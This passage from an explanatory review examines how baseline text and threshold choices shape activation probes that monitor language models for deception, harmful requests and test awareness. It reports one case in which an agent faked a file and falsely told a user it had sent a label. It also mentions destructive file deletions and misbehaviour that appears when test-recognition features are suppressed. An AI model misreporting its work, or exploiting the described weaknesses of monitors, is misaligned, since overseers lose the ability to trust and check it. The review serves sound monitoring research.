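| 99th percentile of pooled tokens | 1.0 | 3 of 100 | Caught |
| Exceeded by 1% of replies | 1.8 | 1 of 100 | Missed |

The pooled rule seems to produce a better detector, but its real false positive rate is three times the stated one.

Without the three short replies, the pooled rule sets the threshold too high instead of too low. The threshold is still 1.0, but no benign reply now averages more than 0.05. The rule would therefore miss a deceptive reply averaging 0.8, which a threshold based on whole replies would catch. Whether the pooled threshold is too high or too low depends on how reply length and score are related in the baseline. In Cooney and colleagues' replication, correcting the rule lowered the detection rate, so the pooled threshold must have been too low, as in the version with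 short replies.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the probe, noted that small changes, such as the choice of layer, could greatly change the share of deceptive replies caught. If each model in a comparison wrote its own baseline, the pooled rule would add another source of error. Two models could get different thresholds just because one wrote longer answers.

### One threshold rule on many models

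Cooney and colleagues applied the corrected rule to more than 30 open-weight models and compared four lie detectors. The first is the statement-trained probe just described. The second is a probe they designed, which asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation at its yes or no. The third asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies it by the probabilities of its answers. They set the threshold for these three to flag 1% of Alpaca replies. The fourth is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and reply and rates its confidence that the model lied, with a fixed cut-off of 8 out of 10.

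| Detector | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies, lowest to highest model | Median balanced accuracy on models trained to hide something | Median AUROC on the same trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement-trained probe | 0.64–0.95 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.68–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.74–0.94 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro as judge | 0.52–0.99 | 0.82 | – |

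All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. The judge's result on the trained models overstates how well it works, because the researchers kept only cases in which the model's reasoning revealed what it was hiding.

The same 1% rule on the same benign collection therefore produces detectors that perform very differently across models. On Gemma-4-31B, the statement-trained probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 and the "did you lie?" probe had 0.68. On Qwen3.6-27B, the statement-trained probe had 0.84 and the "did you lie?" probe had 0.88.

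Changing the training data can reverse such differences between models. When the researchers trained the statement probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied examples, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5-27B and rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B, a closely related model of the same size.

The two probes had the same median AUROC on the trained models, but the "did you lie?" probe separated lies from honest replies noticeably better at its threshold, possibly because its baseline resembled its target more closely. This probe always takes its score from a one-word answer to the same question, on both Alpaca and the test conversations. The statement-trained probe averages over whole replies, so differences in their content and length can affect its score. Cooney and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and differences in the shapes of the two probes' score distributions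 could also produce the gap.

Changing the kind of lie can make a threshold fail even without fine-tuning. In one test, the researchers told Qwen3.5-27B the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing. The honest comparison questions were about things such as the user's age or hair colour. Here the statement-trained probe had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, compared with 0.95 on the same model's other prompted lies. Its AUROC was also low, at 0.68, so a better threshold could have recovered only part of the loss.

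### Reading one model's transcripts with another

An auditor could avoid the problem of different zero points by having a single model read every suspect's transcripts, so that all the scores come from one probe on one model's activations. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of detector in *AgentDecept*, but they used it to find deceptive transcripts, not to compare models.

The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and added pressures such as a corrupted file or an order from a supposed authority. In one case, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that and told the user it had sent the printable label. A judge model compared each agent's reports with a record of its actions, and labelled misleading reports as falsification,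 concealment or equivocation.

The researchers then fed transcripts from Gemini agents to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe for each label on its activations. A transcript's score was the highest score of any token the agent wrote. They set the thresholds on neutral turns (a turn is one step of a conversation) but counted detections over whole transcripts.

| Share of neutral turns flagged | Falsification caught, of 37 transcripts | Any of the three types caught, of 39 transcripts |
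|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The AUROC was 0.979 for falsification and 0.943 for the three types together. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 2% tripled the falsifications caught, from seven to 21. Many deceptive transcripts must therefore score between the two thresholds, so a small error in setting the threshold can greatly change how many are caught. The sample was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 18.9% detection rate is wide, from about 10% to 34%.

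The false positive rates in the table are per turn, and the agents' runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. At most about 5% of the honest transcripts, or 14 of the 295 without falsification, could have been flagged. This limit follows from the AUROC of 0.979. If a threshold catches a share t of the deceptive transcripts and flags a share f of the honest ones, AUROC can't exceed 1 − f(1 − t), and here t = 0.568. If 2% of turns raised independent false alarms, 28% of honest 16-turn transcripts would contain at least one, which is well above the limit.

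Either the false alarms were concentrated in a few transcripts, or the neutral turns tended to score higher than the turns in those 295 transcripts. If the neutral turns did score higher, a threshold set on honest transcripts would have been lower and would have caught more falsifications. The published rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the detection figures depend on the benign material as well as on the probe.

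The reading model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processes only the text of the transcript, so its activations can't reveal anything that Gemini computed but didn't write down. The probe can detect a report that contradicts an earlier error message, but it would be much less useful against a sandbagger whose wrong answers look like honest mistakes. That is the case where auditors most want to examine the suspect's own activations. The zero point would be the same for every suspect, but differences in writing style could still shift the scores.

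### Similar AUROC, different detection rates

A high AUROC is weak evidence of good detection at a 1% false positive rate. A detector that caught nothing at false positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would still have an AUROC of 0.99, because rates below 1% make up only 1% of the area that AUROC measures.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared six ways of finding a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It used 12 models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. These were a base model, a chat model and a version of the chat model altered to stop it refusing requests, from each of four families.

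Three of the methods learn from labelled harmful and harmless prompts. One takes the difference between the average activations for the two groups, another adjusts the direction to improve the ranking, and the third uses angles between activations. Of the other three, one uses the direction in which harmless prompts vary most, one uses the angle from the average harmless prompt, and one uses a random direction.

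| Method | Average AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Direction adjusted to improve the ranking | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference between averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angles, with labelled examples | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| The three methods without labelled harmful prompts | below 0.78 | below 5% |

The top two methods differed by 0.007 in AUROC but by nine percentage points in detection rate. Among models with an AUROC above 0.96, detection rates varied by up to 34 points. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts and detected 30.4% of the harmful ones.

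Llorente-Saguer set each threshold on the same harmless prompts used to measure false positives, so these figures reflect ideally placed thresholds and don't test whether a threshold transfers. They do show how much the choice of harmless prompts could matter. The harmless prompts were 500 Alpaca instructions and 250 safe XSTest prompts, so a threshold allowing 1% false positives depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring ones. With XSTest as the only source of harmless prompts, ShieldGemma caught between 14.5% and 30.5% of harmful prompts, depending on the harmful collection.

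The input format also had a large effect. For the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer fitted and tested directions on last-token activations, once with raw prompts and once with each model's chat template. The template raised average detection from 69.3% to 90.8%, while AUROC rose only from 0.972 to 0.993. An auditor who formatted one model's input correctly and another's incorrectly could mistake the resulting gap in detection for a difference between the models.

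In three model families, a direction fitted on a base model also worked well on the chat model made from it, with AUROC falling by at most 0.010. In Gemma-3, AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.922, and detection at 1% false positives fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. Chat training had rotated the best direction by 73 degrees. The threshold was already ideal for the chat model, so a new baseline could not have restored the lost detections, but fitting a direction on the chat model itself did.

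### When more benign data doesn't help

Maple's elevation disappeared when the researchers used Alpaca as the baseline, but work on probes for dangerous biology and chemistry suggests that auditors may need more than larger benign samples. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that score a conversation while the model is still writing. Such probes often flag harmless conversations that contain expert biological terms. Builders of an earlier probe had already included a substantial amount of harmless material from the field in its training data, but the false alarms persisted.

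He and colleagues attribute this partly to how the probes combine token scores. Many probes give most of the weight to the few highest-scoring tokens, so a handful of technical terms can decide the result. Their alternative averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows, so several passages have to look suspicious to produce a high score. They also penalise uneven scores in harmless conversations during training. At a 1% false positive rate, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful conversations (in relative terms) than strong earlier probes of the same kind.

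The improvement varied by subject. On the chemistry tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between runs. The new probe still performed poorly on long professional conversations full of technical terms.

This is limited evidence against larger samples. He and colleagues point to false alarms that remained after others had added benign data, but they don't compare the same probe with and without those data, which may have reduced false alarms without eliminating them. The data were also added to the training set, which changes the probe's weights, while adding data to a baseline changes only the level from which an auditor measures. Deception probes in audits usually average over every token, so a single technical term has less influence on them, but a repeated habit like Baobab's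 double negatives can still raise the average.

Whether a better baseline helps depends on why the harmless text scores high. In the invented example below, two probes' scores match each other on ordinary chat and on harmless expert biology, but differ on harmful biology requests. The scores in every group have a standard deviation of 1, and each threshold flags 1% of the text used to set it.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
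|---|---|---|
| Average score on ordinary chat | 0 | 0 |
| Average score on harmless expert biology | 2 | 2 |
| Average score on harmful biology requests | 6 | 2.5 |
| Threshold from chat (2.33): harmless biology flagged | 37% | 37% |
| Threshold from chat (2.33): harmful requests caught | over 99% | 57% |
| Threshold from expert biology (4.33): harmless biology flagged | 1% | 1% |
| Threshold from expert biology (4.33): harmful requests caught | 95% | 3% |

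Probe A separates harmful from harmless biology well, but the chat baseline puts its threshold in the wrong place. Setting the threshold on harmless biology fixes this. Probe B mostly detects biology, so setting its threshold the same way stops the false alarms but makes it miss nearly all harmful biology. Using 10,000 chats instead of 100 would help neither probe, because the chat threshold would stay near 2.33.

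An auditor who looks only at benign text can't tell the two probes apart, because both raise the same false alarms and stop raising them when the auditor changes the baseline. To tell them apart, the auditor needs examples of the bad behaviour in the same kind of text, such as scripted deceptive answers to biology questions alongside honest ones.

Sadhu and colleagues built a test in which a probe that ignores the rule can do no better than chance. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant accounts below $1,000 if they are personal and below $5,000 if they are institutional. A second version of the rule swaps the two limits. Applying simplified checks to a dormant personal account holding $2,500 breaks the first version and complies with the second, while the reverse is true for an institutional account with the same balance. Every description therefore appears once as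 a violation and once as compliant. A score based on the description alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so no choice of threshold or baseline can make it separate violations from compliant cases.

On 800 such cases, the researchers' existing probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54, and the guard models did no better. The best probe retrained on these cases reached 0.67. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason step by step, it scored 0.849 on a sample of 160 cases, so the cases are solvable.

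Probes can also depend on superficial features. On the original compliance cases, a direction fitted to separate positive from negative film reviews reached an average AUROC of 0.914, close to the compliance probe's 0.952. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case made the compliance probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had detected. The probe takes its score from the last token, so the ending matters most. *Why Probe Fails* (2025) likewise reports that probes relied on trigger words and instruction patterns.

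A probe sometimes learns the wrong feature because of its benign sample. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every harmful prompt in AdvBench, a standard collection, ended with a full stop, while the benign Alpaca instructions usually had no closing punctuation. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any directions. A probe trained on the original prompts could have passed every test against more Alpaca instructions and then flagged other harmless prompts because they ended in a full stop.

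## How baselines are used in deployed monitors and developers' model assessments

A company that monitors its own model can use benign text from real users as its baseline instead of a public collection such as Alpaca. A deployed monitor watches a single model, usually for misuse, so its scores don't need the same zero point as another model's, and its builders can set the threshold using thousands of prompts. A developer assessing a new model before release often compares it with an older model or a checkpoint (a copy saved during training), and may have only a few curated sets of text for the comparison. A monitor with a badly set threshold refuses harmless requests or sends them for unnecessary checks, while a bad baseline in an assessment can cast suspicion on a whole model, as happened to Maple.

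### Gemini probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind has built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of these probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes read the activations for the user's prompt, not for the model's reply.

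The researchers set each threshold using only short prompts, of which 8,283 were benign and 483 were attacks. The benign prompts came from user traffic with personal details removed and from data used to train Gemini. None of them were about coding, but the researchers tested the thresholds on 33,132 short benign prompts that were all about coding.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, rather than fixing a false positive rate in advance. They gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary prompts and 5 to the share of attacks missed. Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it catches at least one more percentage point of attacks for every 0.1 percentage points it adds to the false positive rate.

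To test long inputs, they attached whole code repositories to benign coding requests, producing prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built long attacks in a similar way.

| Probe | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe (learned weighted average) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
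| Linear, highest value of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

Averaging scores across a prompt's tokens made probes miss attacks. A 300-token harmful request that scores 3 points above the surrounding code raises the average score of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.001 points. An audit that averages a deception probe's scores could likewise miss a single deceptive passage in a very long transcript.

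Taking the maximum solved that problem but caused false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high score. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of benign 1,000-token prompts. If token scores were independent, a benign prompt 900 times as long would have a 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.01%, chance of staying below the threshold, so the probe would flag nearly every benign prompt of that length. The real rates were lower, presumably because token scores within a prompt are far from independent.

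The probe that the researchers selected for further work computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It flagged 10 of the 812 long benign prompts, although the researchers had used no long prompts to train it or set its threshold. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. The paper describes the original attention probe as flagging too many long prompts, but in the paper's results that probe flagged none of the benign ones and failed by missing attacks.

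Each probe had one threshold for all prompt lengths, so these rates don't show whether a separate threshold for long prompts would have been enough. It might have helped the probes that use a maximum, since they missed few or no long attacks and could have used a higher threshold.

False alarms also depended on the subject. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.71% of harmless security questions, such as how a past data breach worked. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on such questions acceptable, but a security student asking them would set off the probe almost ten times as often as someone sending ordinary short prompts.

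A monitor depends less on any one threshold if it can send borderline prompts to a second model. Kramár and colleagues tested a system that allowed prompts with low probe scores, flagged those with high scores and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Anthropic's choice of benign text

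Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons, and in 2025 it published tests of versions built on probes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained these versions on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the researchers expected far more false positives than on ordinary traffic. A threshold that flags 1% of such harmless prompts would probably flag much less than 1% of what users write, but it would miss attacks that a lower threshold would catch.

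The researchers measured how many attacks each classifier caught at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. They averaged the results on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Ordinary AUROC gives almost no weight to such low rates, and they found detection at any single false positive rate too noisy.

For the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. At these thresholds, Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic, while a newer classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together, refused 0.038%. Their refusal rates on Anthropic's own traffic therefore differed by a factor of nearly two, even though their rates on WildChat were the same.

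Both rates were below 0.1%, possibly because WildChat contains more harmful requests than Anthropic's traffic. When the threshold is this strict, even a few harmful conversations in the "benign" data can noticeably inflate the measured false positive rate. For example, a threshold that flags 0.1% of 100,000 conversations flags 100. If 60 of those are real attempts to get dangerous information, only 40 are false alarms, and the true false positive rate is 0.04%.

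Even with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate language models did. Refusal rates on WildChat didn't show this difference, probably because general chat contains too few such requests to affect the threshold.

Anthropic's final system runs a probe on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. It then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's. Throughout December 2025, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received, so the probe could have a loose threshold.

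The researchers compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for an earlier system. The probe can't account for most of that improvement, because the previous-generation classifiers in the same study refused only 0.073% without a probe.

They set one threshold using examples of attacks, without any benign text. In an intermediate system with two language-model classifiers, they made the first sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing. About 10% of traffic then went to the second classifier. Benign traffic determined only how much computation the system needed.

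### Probabilities that are too low

A monitor's builder could avoid collecting benign text by treating the probe's output as a probability and flagging anything above 0.5. This would have worked badly for McKenzie and colleagues' probes, which look for conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. The probes consistently underestimated the stakes when compared with labels from GPT-4o. For example, if GPT-4o labelled as high-stakes half of the conversations that a probe scored at 0.3, a cut-off of 0.5 would miss that half.

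A threshold that flags a fixed share of benign conversations avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every probability were too low but the order were right, the threshold would be lower too. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues write in an informal summary that underestimating the probabilities isn't necessarily a problem for filtering, but would need to be corrected for decisions that directly affect users.

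McKenzie and colleagues work around the problem by sending the conversations closest to the median score to a larger model, but this method relies on the make-up of their test data. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was a reasonable guess at the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary conversations. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, the middle 10% of scores would belong almost entirely to ordinary conversations, and the larger model would rarely receive the high-stakes ones. They say they would not recommend this rule for a deployed system.

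At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with about 55% for the best language-model monitor. They therefore suggest using probes as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20 to 40% may be tolerable. Retraining with labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run can also raise its AUROC, which adding benign text to a baseline can't do. Thirty-two examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.

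### Subtracting the average of 100 conversations

*LLM Concept Probe Dashboard* (2025), a small open project, uses a simple baseline. It runs probes for concepts such as cold, mathematics and jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). For each probe, the software scores 100 random WildChat conversations, stores the mean and subtracts it from every later score. The scores are in standard deviations of the probe's negative examples.

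The correction matters more here than in most systems because the dashboard accumulates scores as the model writes. After t tokens, it divides their sum by √t, so a constant offset b contributes b√t, which grows with the length of the reply. Without the correction, the 1.99 offset of the probe for helpful responses would alone contribute about 40 points after 400 tokens.

The project's documentation claims 90% fewer false positives, but the only test it shows uses one neutral prompt, "Tell me about water". The number of false triggers fell from six to one, a reduction of 83%. One prompt is very weak evidence of how well the correction works in general. The documentation also says that AUROC did not change, but subtracting a constant cannot change AUROC.

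The jailbreak probe had the largest offset, 2.83, which the documentation attributes to adversarial prompts in WildChat. These prompts helped raise the baseline, so a jailbreak attempt has to score 2.83 standard deviations higher to set off the probe.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sets of control text

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, compares the finished model with an early checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers used one sparse autoencoder for both versions, after checking that it worked about equally well on different checkpoints. They averaged each feature's activity over the tokens in a set of texts, then ranked the features by how much this average rose during training.

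On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most between the early checkpoint and the finished model. Anthropic concluded that the finished model represents such scenarios as artificial more strongly.

Two other sets of text served mainly as controls. The features barely changed on documents from the model's original training data. On random chat questions written by a language model, many features changed a lot, but most of them represented chat formatting, such as the colon after "Human". An investigator who had used only the documents as a control might have mistaken a general change in how the model handles chat for a reaction to the tests. The features for fake content were not among the ten largest increases on random chat, which is some evidence that they didn't rise merely because of the chat format.

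Neither control closely resembles the tests, several of which give the model a job, tools and company emails. None of Anthropic's eight sets of text consisted of similar office tasks without the temptation. One set of test scenarios also closely resembled scenarios Anthropic had used in training, so greater familiarity could have contributed to the increase.

For that set, the researchers measured only the prompts, so both versions processed the same text. For the other misbehaviour tests they included the model's responses, so a feature for fake content might have been active because the model had just written that it was being tested. The card doesn't state whether the two versions processed the same responses, and it doesn't describe subtracting the change on a control set from the change on the tests.

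Anthropic also checked whether such features affected the model's behaviour by suppressing them, along with other directions related to recognising a test, while the finished model worked through 100 of the scenarios. Its rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to as much as 8 or 9% for some directions, while suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour. This links the model's recognition of tests to its behaviour without using benign text as a baseline, although Anthropic could not rule out that some directions also represented ethical behaviour.

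### Comparisons in the Claude Mythos Preview card

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares internal signals in several more ways. Many of these analyses used early versions of the model.

| Comparison | Control data | Text | Normalisation | Second baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5: early checkpoint and finished model | Training documents and random chat | Same prompts in one test set; responses included in others | One autoencoder; average over tokens | Yes |
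| Mythos Preview: base and final models | No separate benign set described | Same opening text for both | Not stated | None described |
| Mythos Preview: training transcripts and a calibration set | Contents not stated | On-policy training transcripts | 99th percentile of the calibration set | None described |
| Mythos Preview: tests and internal use | 465 coding transcripts | On-policy in both cases | Share of turns | None described |

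The comparison with the base model used directions that represent emotions and personality traits. The emotion directions were mostly about as active in both versions, while the directions for traits linked to rigour were more active in the final model. Both versions read the same text, but without a benign control, it is unclear whether the rigour directions would also be more active in the final model on text such as ordinary prose.

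To monitor training, Anthropic recorded the highest activity of selected features in each transcript, including features for deception and unsafe behaviour. It flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile of a "calibration set", but the section describing this monitoring doesn't give the set's contents or size. A transcript's length could affect its maximum, as it did for Gemini. Monitoring more features also makes false flags more likely. If 20 features each flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts independently, about 18% of those transcripts would be flagged at least once.

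Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. Researchers then read the most worrying groups. A poor calibration set would therefore waste reviewers' time or hide some cases, but it would not by itself lead Anthropic to judge the model deceptive.

Anthropic used a much closer control when it studied destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete. It compared activations just before such an action with those just before the model stopped to think, in otherwise similar transcripts. Directions for positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions. This comparison is within a single model, like the one of Cedar with and without its password, so it doesn't need a shared zero point.

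Anthropic looked for signs that the model recognised a test, using a tool that describes individual activations in words. The tool found such signs, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns during automated behavioural tests. The control was a set of transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, where the tool found signs in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. This shows that the tool doesn't detect test awareness everywhere. But the control consisted of coding work, while the tests often involved serious dilemmas, and Anthropic warns that false positives could be more common in real high-stakes conversations. The tool's results also agreed only weakly with those of a probe for the same property.

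### Unlabelled traffic and unpublished false alarms

Real traffic is plentiful, but developers rarely have labels for it. Suppose a monitor flags 0.05% of traffic, as Anthropic's did. If the harmful requests it catches make up 0.01% of traffic, four in five flags are false alarms, but if they make up 0.04%, one in five is. In both cases the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%, so developers can still use unlabelled traffic to set a useful upper limit on that rate. They can't use it to measure how many harmful requests the monitor misses, so they also test the monitor with deliberate attacks.

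The overall rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If one request in a thousand came from a professional chemist and the monitor flagged 10% of those requests, those flags would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate.

Developers seldom publish the benign models or checkpoints that they wrongly suspected, so there is little record of mistakes in model assessments. Anthropic describes discarding false alarms from Mythos Preview's training transcripts, but doesn't say how many. The Sonnet 4.5 comparison covers the training of one model, so it doesn't show how often harmless training would make the same features rise. AISI could report its mistake about Maple because the organisers of the audit had built the benign models themselves.
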